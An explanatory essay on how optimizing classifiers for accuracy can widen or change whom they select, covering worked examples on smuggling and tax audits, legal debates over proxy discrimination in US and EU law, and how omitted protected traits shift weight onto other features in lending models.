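# How optimizing a classifier for accuracy can change and widen whom it targets

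## How a classifier comes to select people nobody described

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail. Tax authorities use them to choose whom to audit, welfare agencies to decide which claims need a second look, and courts in the United States to estimate which defendants might become violent if released. Police forces, armies and border agencies use them to search for people who fit a description of someone dangerous. Designers start with a description in words, such as "people who commit benefit fraud", and the classifier produces a list of names. The people on the list do not always fit the description, and the mismatch can grow as designers improve the classifier's scores.

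### From a description to a list of names

Designers start with data on past cases, in which each person has a label recording whether they count as an example of the target. Each person also has features, the information the classifier uses, such as the size of a claim, the number of past jobs or the hour of a border crossing. A network feature is one drawn from a person's contacts, such as calls or shared groups, arrests or addresses. Training searches many possible ways of weighting the features for the one whose output best matches the labels. The result is a formula that turns any person's features into a score, which users usually read as the probability that the label applies. Somebody then picks a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it.

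Training gives weight to any feature that helps match the labels, regardless of why it helps. The feature may be part of the conduct in question. It may correlate with age or race, which in turn correlate with the label. People in the field call this a proxy, meaning a feature or combination of features that carries information about something else. (When the use of a proxy amounts to unlawful discrimination is a separate question with its own legal literature.) Or the people who made the labels may have used the feature themselves. If inspectors spent years visiting one district, that district's postcode will predict recorded fraud, whatever its residents do.

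The choice of labels can bias a classifier, as the choice of features can. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) contrasts spam, which people can roughly agree on, with a "good" employee, which a company has to define for its hiring system. A company might choose "rarely late" as its label. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that choice puts them at a disadvantage even where they do the job better. Labels can also be scarce, since an agency that knows only a handful of a group's members has hardly any to train on.

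A classifier's stated target is the description its owners would give of the people it should find. Its effective target is the people it actually selects, given its labels, features and threshold. Specification drift occurs when the gap between the two grows without anyone openly deciding that it should.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how a project's target changed as a team worked on it. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at an American e-commerce company. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its managers hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team first took quality to mean that a lead could get finance, and then that a particular dealer would approve the loan. Few dealers shared their approval decisions, so the team used credit scores, which it had only as rough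 ranges and for about a tenth of its leads. The market conventionally treated 500 as the dividing line, so "find good leads" became "find people with a credit score above 500". Colleagues discussed every step, and each was sensible given the data they had. The models did barely better than chance and the company halted the project, so the case is evidence of how targets shift, not of harm. By the end, a business analyst was explaining the failure as a difficulty in telling low credit scores apart, and he no longer mentioned the original goal.

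Pressure to change what a classifier predicts often comes from the performance measure. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare for *Measurement as Bricolage*. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found heart disease hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was much more closely related to the blood markers already in the data. Several kept strict cut-offs for predictive performance but accepted a looser fit between the label and the concept it stood for, probably because it is easier to hold a project to a single number than to the meaning of a word. One went ahead with a project only if its AUC, a measure of ranking quality, reached 0.7. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, so it cannot show how common this is.

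### What "accuracy" can mean

"Accuracy" can refer to several measures, which can move in opposite directions. Overall error counts both false alarms and missed targets. Precision is the share of flagged people who meet the stated target. Recall is the share of true targets that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the stated target whom the system flags. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

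How informative any of these figures is depends on the base rate, the share of the population that truly meets the stated target. If one person in a hundred is a target, a system that flags nobody is right 99% of the time. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for spotting early cancer in the gullet, warns that even a low false positive rate can produce a prohibitive number of false alarms because the healthy majority is so large.

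AUC does not reveal the problem because it measures how well a classifier separates targets from non-targets, regardless of how many there are of each. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two cohorts, both with an AUC of 0.934. In the cohort where half are true cases, 94.4% of the alerts are correct, compared with 47.2% in the cohort where 5% are.

### Two features and 100,000 people

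Suppose that the stated target is the 1,000 people in a region of 100,000 who carry goods for smugglers, a base rate of 1%. The customs service has data on two features. The conduct feature, such as regular cash payments for storage units, is present in 40% of the carriers and 0.5% of everyone else. The contact feature, a call to a number already on file, is present in 70% of the carriers and 5% of everyone else. Assume the two features are independent among the carriers and also independent among everyone else.

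Flagging people on conduct alone selects 895 people, 400 of whom are smugglers. It raises 495 false alarms and misses 600 smugglers, for a total of 1,095 errors. Flagging nobody makes only 1,000 errors, so it is the better choice if the only goal is to minimize mistakes.

Adding the contact feature splits the population into four groups.

| Conduct | Contact | Smugglers | Others | Total | Share who are smugglers |
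|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 280 | 25 | 305 | 92% |
| Yes | No | 120 | 470 | 590 | 20% |
| No | Yes | 420 | 4,925 | 5,345 | 8% |
| No | No | 180 | 93,580 | 93,760 | 0.2% |

The rule with the fewest errors flags a group only if more than half its members are smugglers. Only the group that shows the conduct and also knows somebody on file qualifies. The list shrinks to about 305 people, and precision rises from 45% to 92%. However, it now omits 590 people who showed the conduct but had no such contact, and 120 of them are smugglers. The system no longer targets smugglers who work alone, although nobody proposed excluding them.

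A manager who must find 80% of the smugglers with the same classifier can't rely on the conduct feature alone, because only 400 of the 1,000 smugglers have it. The manager has to add the people who have the contact feature but not the conduct feature, and the list grows to about 6,240 people, of whom 820 are smugglers. About 5,345 people, or six in seven, are listed only because of their contacts, and 4,925 of these have nothing to do with smuggling.

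| Rule | People flagged | Smugglers among them | Precision | Recall | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 1,000 |
| Conduct alone | 895 | 400 | 45% | 40% | 1,095 |
| Both features, fewest errors | 305 | 280 | 92% | 28% | 745 |
| Both features, at least 80% recall | 6,240 | 820 | 13% | 82% | 5,600 |

AUC rises from 0.70 with the conduct feature alone to 0.89 with both features. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it is the same whether the list has shrunk by two thirds or grown sevenfold. The contact feature, a phone call, has an AUC of about 0.83 on its own, so a team that chose features by AUC would pick it before the conduct feature, even though only 12% of the people it flags are smugglers.

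Added features change who is selected, while the goal and the threshold determine how many. Optimizing for accuracy can narrow the targeted group as well as widen it. The two-feature score selects different people than conduct alone, except when the customs service can investigate exactly 895 people, in which case both select the same 895. On a shorter list, contacts determine which of the people with the conduct stay. On a longer list, the extra names are people who have contacts but not the conduct, until there are no more of them to add.

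This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose all 495 non-smugglers who pay cash for storage had also called a number on file, perhaps because the number belongs to the storage company. The group with both features would then contain 280 smugglers and 495 others, and the rule with the fewest errors would leave it out. That rule would flag only the 120 people who pay cash and have not called a number on file, all of them smugglers. Among people who pay cash, those who had called a number on file would therefore not be flagged.

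### The same number of audits, different taxpayers

Tax data show that changing the classifier can change who is selected even when the number selected stays fixed. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Black, Elzayn and colleagues used about 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. They trained classifiers to predict who had understated their tax by more than $200, then simulated auditing the top-ranked 0.644% of taxpayers. With a simple statistical method, close to the one the IRS has historically used, 12.8% of the audits were of people with nothing substantial to correct. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can fit more complicated patterns, that share fell to 3.5%.

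The random forest had much higher precision, but it selected nobody from the top fifth of earners and concentrated on lower-middle and middle incomes. Simulated revenue fell from $6.07 billion to $3.05 billion. The gain in precision came from a more flexible method, not from new features as in the smuggling example, but the label links the two cases. It treats a $250 slip and a hidden fortune as the same thing, so maximizing the chance of finding *some* misreport does not favor finding the fortune. When Black and colleagues switched to predicting the amount, audits moved up the income scale and revenue rose to $10.22 billion. The share of fruitless audits also rose, to 23.3%, so anyone judging by that share alone would have rejected the model that raised more revenue.

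The IRS's real audits also depend on the choice of goal. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The range is wide because the IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighborhoods. Much of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The researchers also simulated two systems that could both fairly be described as targeting people who underreport tax. The one designed to find overclaimed credits selected Black claimants at higher rates than others, while the one designed to find the most underpaid tax from any source selected them at lower rates.

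### Rare targets need very strong evidence

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the effect of the base rate into one formula. The likelihood ratio of a flag, LR, is its recall divided by its false positive rate. With π for the base rate,

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR)).

At a base rate of 1%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time. The conduct feature in the smuggling example has a ratio of 80 (40% over 0.5%), which falls just short. The contact feature has a ratio of 14. Because the two features are independent, their ratios multiply to 1,120 when both are present, which gives the 92%.

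If the rule that finds 82% of smugglers is used in a region where smuggling is rarer, with 100 smugglers among 100,000 people, recall stays at 82% and AUC at 0.89, but precision drops from 13% to about 1.5%. A designer who tested the system in the first region and reported only its AUC would not notice this drop.

Pollanen applies the formula to the tools American courts use before trial. In most jurisdictions, 2% to 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony during release. At a rate of 3%, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for its "high risk" flag to be right half the time, and he estimates that existing tools have ratios between 2 and 6. He calculates directly from only one public dataset, which covers a Florida county, and infers the rest from published AUCs. But even the highest estimate is less than a fifth of the required ratio, so the tools would fall short even if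 his estimates were much too low.

### Four routes from one target to another

The group a classifier selects can change when its developers loosen the labels, add features, lower the threshold, or count contacts as evidence. A single system can combine several of these changes.

A label can become broader than its intended target when the target is hard to observe. *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) cites the British Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to find fraudulent welfare claims. Fraud requires intent, which a claim form does not record, so the department labeled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy. This grouped honest mistakes with fraud. Independent investigations later found that the system's errors fell unevenly by age and disability, among other traits. Ordinary testing cannot reveal this change of target, since a classifier can score well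 while predicting the wrong thing. As Passi and Barocas point out, test cases usually get their labels by the same process as the training cases.

Coston proposes checking whether the scores predict the intended outcome better than they predict something they should not, such as race. If they don't, the system fails the check. In a trial on admissions, a model passed for gender but did not pass for race. The check takes little work and seems worth running, but it covers only the unwanted quantities that someone named beforehand.

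A model can reproduce a prejudice against a group only to the extent that its features reveal who belongs to the group. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed a fifth of a disadvantaged group's favorable training labels to unfavorable, then tested the models on unaltered labels. The gap in recall between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21 in a dataset on income, while the gap between ethnic groups stayed at 0.05 in one on employment. The results differed because the income features revealed more about group membership. A separate classifier could predict gender from the rest of the income data with an AUC of 0.93, but ethnicity from the employment data with an AUC of only 0.68. Adding features can therefore turn a tolerable flaw in the labels into a serious one.

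Adding features does not always make a classifier less fair. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports experiments that gave four standard kinds of model more and more features. Total unfairness between groups, on the measure it uses, fell roughly in step with error, though its make-up and sometimes its direction changed. This supports using richer data, but the result concerns differences between groups, and a system can treat groups more evenly while selecting individuals who are further from the stated description.

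Lowering the threshold needs no new data and no retraining. In the smuggling example, the same scores can produce a list of 305 people or one of 6,240. The change can look administrative, a response to a bigger budget, a quota or a demand to miss fewer people. But as the threshold falls, each group added to the list contains a smaller share of smugglers. Nine in ten of the people with both features are smugglers, compared with one in five in the next group and one in thirteen in the one after that. The last 180 smugglers have neither feature, and catching them means flagging everyone in the region.

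Adding a person's contacts as a feature helps a classifier find smugglers because of homophily, the tendency of people to have ties with people like themselves. Smugglers know other smugglers, but people also form ties along lines of age, race, religion, language and neighborhood. If most of the smugglers come from one valley, most of the people who phone them will come from there too, and the contact feature becomes a proxy for living in that valley. The feature also measures a person's ties to others rather than their own conduct, and nobody can fully control who calls them.

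A contact appears in the data only if somebody was collecting it. Pollanen models how uneven surveillance affects a score that counts ten yes-or-no risk markers, using parameters chosen to show the mechanism rather than measured. Two groups offend at the same rate of 3%, and offenders in both show the markers at the same rates. Among people who do not offend, each marker appears in 15% of the less policed group and 35% of the more policed one. The same threshold then has a false positive rate of 1.1% in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed one, and precision is 64% in the first and 11% in the second. If offenders in the more policed group also collect more markers, the gap in precision narrows from about sixfold to about fivefold.

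Contacts change a classifier's target most when they become part of the labels as well as the features. Suppose the customs analysts record everyone who has called a number on file as an "associate", and count associates as positive examples the next time they train the system. The number of positives rises from 1,000 to 5,950. The contact feature is present in 95% of them and in nobody else, so its AUC against the new labels rises from 0.83 to 0.97, even though the system finds exactly as many smugglers as before.

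## The legal analysis of features that stand in for race or sex

Discrimination laws often forbid companies to use a trait such as race or sex, even when it would help them predict something they have good reason to know, such as who will repay a loan. If a company leaves the trait out of its data, a classifier may still select people by that trait through proxies. Lawyers disagree about when this breaks the law, and even about what makes a feature a proxy.

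American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than others without a good enough reason, whether or not anyone intended the harm. European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, though its courts count more cases as direct.

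### A Facebook group and a cancer gene

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) treats proxy discrimination as a special case of disparate impact, in which a practice looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group. For proxy discrimination, the practice must also be useful to the company at least partly *because* it falls more heavily on that group.

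The main example is a life insurer that uses a model to set prices and charges members of a Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are inherited and greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are more likely than other applicants to come from families with a history of breast or ovarian cancer. The insurer's stated target is people who will cost it more in claims. Once the model's designers add social media data, the effective target shifts toward people who carry a BRCA variant, though nobody gave the model genetic information. Suppose the insurer works in a state that bars life insurers from using such information (state rules on this vary).

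The higher price also falls disproportionately on Black applicants, so it has a disparate impact by race as well as by genes. Prince and Schwarcz nevertheless count it as proxy discrimination only by genes, because membership of the group would probably no longer help the insurer predict future claims if it knew which applicants carried a variant. Membership would still be about as predictive if the insurer knew their race instead.

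The requirement that the feature be useful because of whom it harms matters when a designer looks for a substitute. If a feature merely happens to be more common in one group, the designer may be able to find another that predicts as well and does less harm. But when a feature works because it picks out the group, any substitute that works as well will probably pick out the group too. Prince and Schwarcz also argue that a good proxy defeats the purpose of the law. Legislators who forbid even statistically sound discrimination want to prevent outcomes such as people with bad genetic test results struggling to find work, and a good proxy indirectly produces the same outcomes.

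Companies have also used proxies on purpose. After twentieth-century laws stopped banks and insurers from considering race, many refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods instead. This practice, known as redlining, was a disguised form of disparate treatment. The insurer in the example, by contrast, wanted only to predict claims, and it may not know that its model uses Facebook groups or why they help.

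### Why removing the obvious proxies often fails

Prince and Schwarcz call unintentional proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" when the forbidden trait is what they term directly predictive, meaning that it improves the prediction in a way that no permitted data available to the model can capture more directly. Some of these traits cause the outcome, such as the mutation for Huntington's disease. People with the mutation almost always develop the disease, and no other information about them predicts it as well. A trait can also stand in for something hard to measure. Young women make fewer car insurance claims than young men partly because they drive more carefully, and insurers have rarely had data on careful driving.

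Better data can solve the driving problem. Data from devices that record sudden stops indicates how carefully someone drives more directly than sex does, so inferring sex improves a model's accuracy less once it has that data. Similarly, an employer who needs tall staff but has no record of height may end up with a model that favors men, and adding height would correct this. New features can therefore bring the effective target closer to the stated one if they measure what the designers care about. They can't do this for Huntington's, where the forbidden trait is itself the cause.

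Lawmakers have tried banning the most likely substitutes along with the trait. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), a 2008 federal law, bars health insurers and employers from using information that includes genetic test results, family medical history and visits to a genetic counselor. But genes still affect health costs, so a model trained without this information can reduce its error by using other data that correlate with the genes. Training therefore puts weight on data such as membership of a support group. Each time the designers delete a proxy, those left are weaker but harder to recognize. Without support group membership, for example, the model may rely on some combination of location, browsing and shopping records, with slightly less accurate results.

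*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) brought the underlying problem, redundant encoding, into the legal debate. The data record a person's membership of a protected group several times over, so deleting the column marked "sex" does not delete the information. The features that reveal it need not be strong predictors individually. Suppose a model has many yes-or-no features, each present in 60% of women and 40% of men and independent of the others within each sex. Guessing someone's sex from one feature is right 60% of the time. Going by the majority of features is right 75% of the time with 11 features and 98% with 101. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but somebody who inspected all 101 separately might not find one that looked like a stand-in for sex.

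"Virtually inevitable" is still too strong as a general claim, because it assumes that the remaining data contain information about the protected trait, and sometimes they contain very little. Ceccon and colleagues could predict gender well from one dataset but ethnicity only poorly from another. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings* found that adding electronic health information to patients' names and addresses revealed little more about race, and the estimates remained noisy. That is good evidence against assuming that every large dataset reveals race, though it doesn't address genetic traits, where Prince and Schwarcz's argument is most persuasive. Their examples are hypothetical, so they show how proxy discrimination could happen but not how often it does.

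### How accuracy becomes a defense

Someone who loses out because of a proxy will rarely be able to prove disparate treatment. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, recounts a 1979 Supreme Court case about a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs. At the time, 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference was disparate treatment by sex only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. Most commentators think that a computer program cannot intend anything, so its owners' intent is what matters. Owners who know what their model is doing have a weaker defense. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a university where accent matches national origin 95% of the time. He argues that the university could face a claim of intentional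 discrimination if it knew this and still rejected people for their accents.

A disparate-impact claim requires no proof of intent. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, the plaintiff first identifies a specific practice and shows that one group fares substantially worse under it. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proposing a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer's purpose but that the employer refuses to adopt. Fagan, writing in early 2025, described similar rules in lending, where loan repayment is plainly a legitimate goal. GINA and state insurance laws have no disparate-impact rule, so this kind of claim would not help the applicant in the BRCA example.

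Accuracy helps the company at two points in a disparate impact case. Barocas and Selbst pointed out that a hiring practice can count as a business necessity if it predicts job performance, and that data mining is designed to find such predictors. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, a proxy improves the prediction, so the company can cite the improvement as its reason for using the feature. If the plaintiff then proposes an alternative, the company can reply that a model without the proxy predicts less well, and both arguments get stronger the more the proxy improves the prediction.

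Fagan shows how small a gain in profit could be enough to justify a feature that skews hiring. In his example, an employer hires 100 people using a model that predicts how much profit each will bring in. The model picks 60 men and 40 women if college major is one of its features, and 50 of each if it is not. When projected profit is $20 million either way, the employer has little excuse for keeping the feature. But if a feature that skews hiring toward men raises projected profit by $100 per person, the employer can claim a business necessity worth $10,000 a year, or 0.05% of the total. Fagan suggests that courts might come to treat such small differences as practical ties. Unless they do, a designer who keeps every feature that improves the score can defend each one as a business necessity.

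An accuracy defense also assumes that the labels are sound. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applicants and trained it on earlier admissions decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* recounts that the selectors had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and that the program reproduced their bias. The program would therefore have looked accurate when tested against those earlier decisions.

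### One zip code, four tests

A zip code is a good feature for comparing the legal tests because it helps predict who will repay a loan and has an ugly history in American lending. Imagine a town with two zip codes, North and South, each with 500 borrowers. North has 400 Black borrowers and 100 white ones, and South has the reverse. In North, 90 borrowers (18%) default, compared with 60 (12%) in South. A lender trains a model on these records, leaving out race, and then rejects everyone from North. If later applicants have the same mix, the lender rejects 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones.

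The default rates for the two zip codes could have arisen in very different ways.

| What drives default | Black, North | White, North | Black, South | White, South | North–South gap within each race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0 points |
| Place only | 18% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 6 points |
| Both | 19% | 14% | 16% | 11% | 3 points |

Race might matter because Black borrowers have less family wealth to fall back on and the lender has no record of wealth. Place might matter because a northern factory closed and hurt everyone nearby. A model with no data on race receives identical records in both cases, so it produces identical scores and rejects the same people.

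Prince and Schwarcz suggest checking whether a feature stops predicting once the protected trait is in the model. If only race drives default, the zip code stops predicting, so it is a proxy. If only place does, the zip code predicts as well as before, and the lender has caused an ordinary disparate impact. In the mixed case, half the gap remains. Hellman reads their test as covering features that predict *only* because they track the trait, and objects that it would miss zip codes, which also track wealth and income. Prince and Schwarcz's definition says "at least in part", so the mixed case should qualify, although their check fits Hellman's narrower reading better. Nobody can run the check without knowing each borrower's race. To prevent discrimination, most states forbid insurers to collect such information, but this also makes proxy discrimination harder to detect.

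Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, propose a two-part test for direct discrimination in EU law. Proxy capacity is how much a feature, or a set of features, reveals about the protected trait. Proxy use is how much the model relies on it to reach its result. A photograph of a face can reveal skin color, for instance, but a model trained on photographs need not use that information to anyone's disadvantage. For direct discrimination, they argue, the feature must have an "inextricable link" to the trait and a significant influence on someone's worse treatment. The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters because a company can try to justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate way of reaching a reasonable goal, but generally can't justify direct discrimination. The EU's highest court rejected the use of gender in setting insurance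 premiums even though gender helps predict claims.

British judges find an inextricable link only if everyone who loses out has the protected trait. The standard case concerned a swimming pool that gave free entry to people of pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Between 60 and 64, only men had to pay, so everyone who lost out because of the difference was male. The EU court has been less strict, and has said that a workplace ban on large religious or political symbols can be direct discrimination even though some people wear them for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues think most of the rulings fit a simpler test, which is whether the feature would have been different *but for* the trait. Under that test, a credit model that rewards marriage discriminates directly against gay couples in a country where they cannot marry.

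The northern zip code would probably fail this test in all three cases. It partly reveals race, and the model certainly uses it, but a fifth of the northerners are white, and race only affects how likely someone is to live there. The lender would face a claim of indirect discrimination and could offer the model's accuracy as a justification. A combination of features could be more closely linked to race or sex. Having attended a school that once took only boys reveals little about someone's sex by itself, but it identifies men when combined with being above a certain age. Courts have not settled how complicated a combination they would accept.

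Fagan would have courts compare models instead of deciding which features are proxies. The Supreme Court case in his title ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023, and he wants a test that works for admissions, jobs and loans. He gives each feature a proxy power, based on how closely it tracks the protected trait and how much it contributes to the prediction. Among equally accurate models, the lender should use the one with the least total proxy power. The northern zip code has the same proxy power in all three cases, since neither its link with race nor its contribution changes. If a model based on credit scores predicts repayment as well with less proxy power, the lender must drop the zip code. If dropping it makes the predictions worse, Fagan mostly leaves the trade-off to lawmakers, though he suggests they could eventually set caps.

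One of Fagan's ways of measuring proxy power has a serious flaw, because it gives a perfect proxy a score of zero. He suggests adding race to a finished model and checking how much this raises its R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. The smaller the rise, the less proxy power he assigns to the model. But if the model already contained a perfect stand-in for race, adding race would not raise R-squared at all. The same problem arises in his own example of a bank that may not consider marital status and instead uses changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. These two features explain all the variation in default, but only because they track divorce. Adding marital status would leave R-squared at 100%, so the model would score zero even though it consists entirely of proxies. Fagan warns that the measure's value depends on context, but it fails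 where a court would most need it to work. He also suggests multiplying a feature's correlation with the trait by its contribution, which avoids the problem, though he considers it potentially inaccurate.

Hellman doubts that statistics can settle whether a feature is a proxy for a trait such as race or sex. People call a feature a proxy because it correlates with the trait in a particular way, because past injustice explains the connection, or because somebody chose the feature to reach the group. All these uses are reasonable, and she sees no way to pick the correct one by studying the word. She argues that people want to know whether the law should treat using the feature as if it were using the trait, with the same heavy burden of justification. She calls a feature that the law should treat this way a normative proxy.

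Whether a feature stands in for race or sex depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits, both of which are disputed. If discriminating means acting *for the reason* that someone is Black, models almost never discriminate, since they have no reasons. If it is enough that being Black *causes* someone's worse treatment, they may discriminate often. Hellman takes the causal view. She also thinks the law protects race and sex because singling people out by these traits is more likely to demean them. She therefore counts a feature as a proxy if using it would send a similarly demeaning message. By this test, a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex. A university that prefers students whose parents have no degree does not use a proxy for race, even if it adopted the preference to admit more Black and Latino students.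 Zip code is a less clear case, but she finds it a plausible proxy for race because redlining gave lending by neighborhood a racial meaning that many people still recognize.

Hellman's draft account explains why people who agree on all the statistics can still disagree about proxies. It is less useful for a model with hundreds of features. A score that combines browsing times with shopping habits has no public meaning, so it is hard to see how it could demean anyone in her sense, however closely it tracked race. Yet designers who delete the features that do have a public meaning are likely to be left with such combinations.

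### If almost every useful feature is partly a proxy

*How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) raises an objection that applies to all of these tests. Accurate decisions often depend on factors that correlate with protected traits, and it is not obvious how strong the correlation must be to cause concern, or how relevant a feature must be to justify using it anyway. Income, debt and credit scores all correlate with race in the United States. Fagan cites average credit scores of 677 for Black people and 734 for white people. A lender that had to give up every such feature would have little information left for deciding whom to lend to.

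Features that seem unrelated to race raise the same problem. Fagan describes a study of about 250,000 purchases on a German shopping site, in which customers' devices, email addresses and shopping times predicted default on small loans better than a credit bureau's score. Customers on mobile phones defaulted 2.14% of the time, compared with 0.74% for those on desktop computers. He suggests that in the United States, choice of phone probably tracks income, which tracks race. In most cases, he rejects a complete ban on proxies because it would block legitimate goals as well as discrimination.

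Prince and Schwarcz can reply that their test requires more than correlation. Insurers use credit records to price car and home insurance, and this almost certainly raises prices more for minority and poorer customers. But the available evidence, they say, suggests that credit records predict claims because they reflect how careful people are, not because they reveal race or income. On that evidence, insurers are not engaging in proxy discrimination, though they may still be causing a disparate impact. This answers the objection in principle, but it requires knowing why each feature works, which Prince and Schwarcz admit is immensely difficult in practice. Women live longer than men partly for biological reasons, partly because they smoke and drink less, and perhaps partly because of hard-to-measure social roles. A model that infers sex from someone's first name to predict lifespan draws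 on all of these together.

Fagan can reply that his test forbids no feature outright. It requires the company to use the least discriminatory model that does the job, so a feature's correlation with race matters only if a less discriminatory one is available. Someone has to look for that model, and a defendant has little reason to look hard. Fagan would leave the search to plaintiffs if they get access to test data. European law limits the problem differently. Weerts and colleagues would prohibit only the features most closely tied to a protected trait and leave courts to weigh the justification for the rest.

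The objection therefore defeats a ban on correlated features, but not a requirement to explain them or to compare them with alternatives. Either requirement is practical only if someone holds data on the protected trait and can rebuild the model. Statisticians' methods for removing a feature's proxy effect and auditors' methods for finding fairer models usually need that data too.

### American law in December 2026

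Federal employment law still prohibits unjustified disparate impact, because Congress wrote the rule into Title VII and has not repealed it. But the executive branch now opposes the rule, and President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability in April 2025. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion on the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office called the guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone. The office said the law should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

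The opinion would make it much easier for an employer to defend a model as accurate. The employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and almost any model that predicts better than chance would meet that standard. The plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and offer an alternative that is just as effective. Courts do not have to accept the opinion, but federal agencies are likely to follow it.

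The EEOC has been retreating in other ways. It sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old disparate-impact guidelines for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). It also voted to propose ending the reports in which employers disclose the make-up of their workforce (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*). Without those reports, it would be harder to notice that a new screening tool had changed who gets hired. The law firm Littler (2026) counts about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, similar to the year before and part of a longer decline. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act still covers AI screening. She is right about the statute, but enforcing it now depends much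 more on private lawsuits and the states.

The most prominent such lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organizations. The plaintiff says its screening blocked him from over 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

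The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, and also asked the judge to break up the age group. The company describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. It says that two companies built the three disputed tools on different data, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. These arguments concern the first step of a disparate-impact case, which is identifying a specific practice that affected everyone who is suing. Three years into the lawsuit, the two sides were still arguing about who had been scored and by which tools, and had not yet addressed whether any feature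 in the software stands in for age or race.

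## Finding and removing proxies in lending models

Courts disagree about what makes a feature a proxy, but statisticians can measure a narrower effect, the extra weight a feature gains because a model leaves out a protected trait. For the simplest models, a formula gives the exact amount. Other methods remove the extra weight, and researchers have tried several on mortgage data. These methods need data on race or ethnicity, which US law mostly bars lenders from collecting.

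### How a feature gains the weight of a missing trait

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose the outcome y really depends on a permitted feature x and a protected trait s:

y = b₀ + b₁x + βs + random error.

If the designer leaves out s and picks the weights that make the squared errors smallest, the expected weight on x is no longer b₁ but

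b₁ + β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x).

The covariance, Cov(x, s), measures how much x and s vary together, and the variance, Var(x), measures how much x varies. Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if the trait has no effect of its own (β = 0) or is uncorrelated with x. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, points out that collecting more data does not help. With s missing, the extra weight on x makes the predictions more accurate, so it is not a training error.

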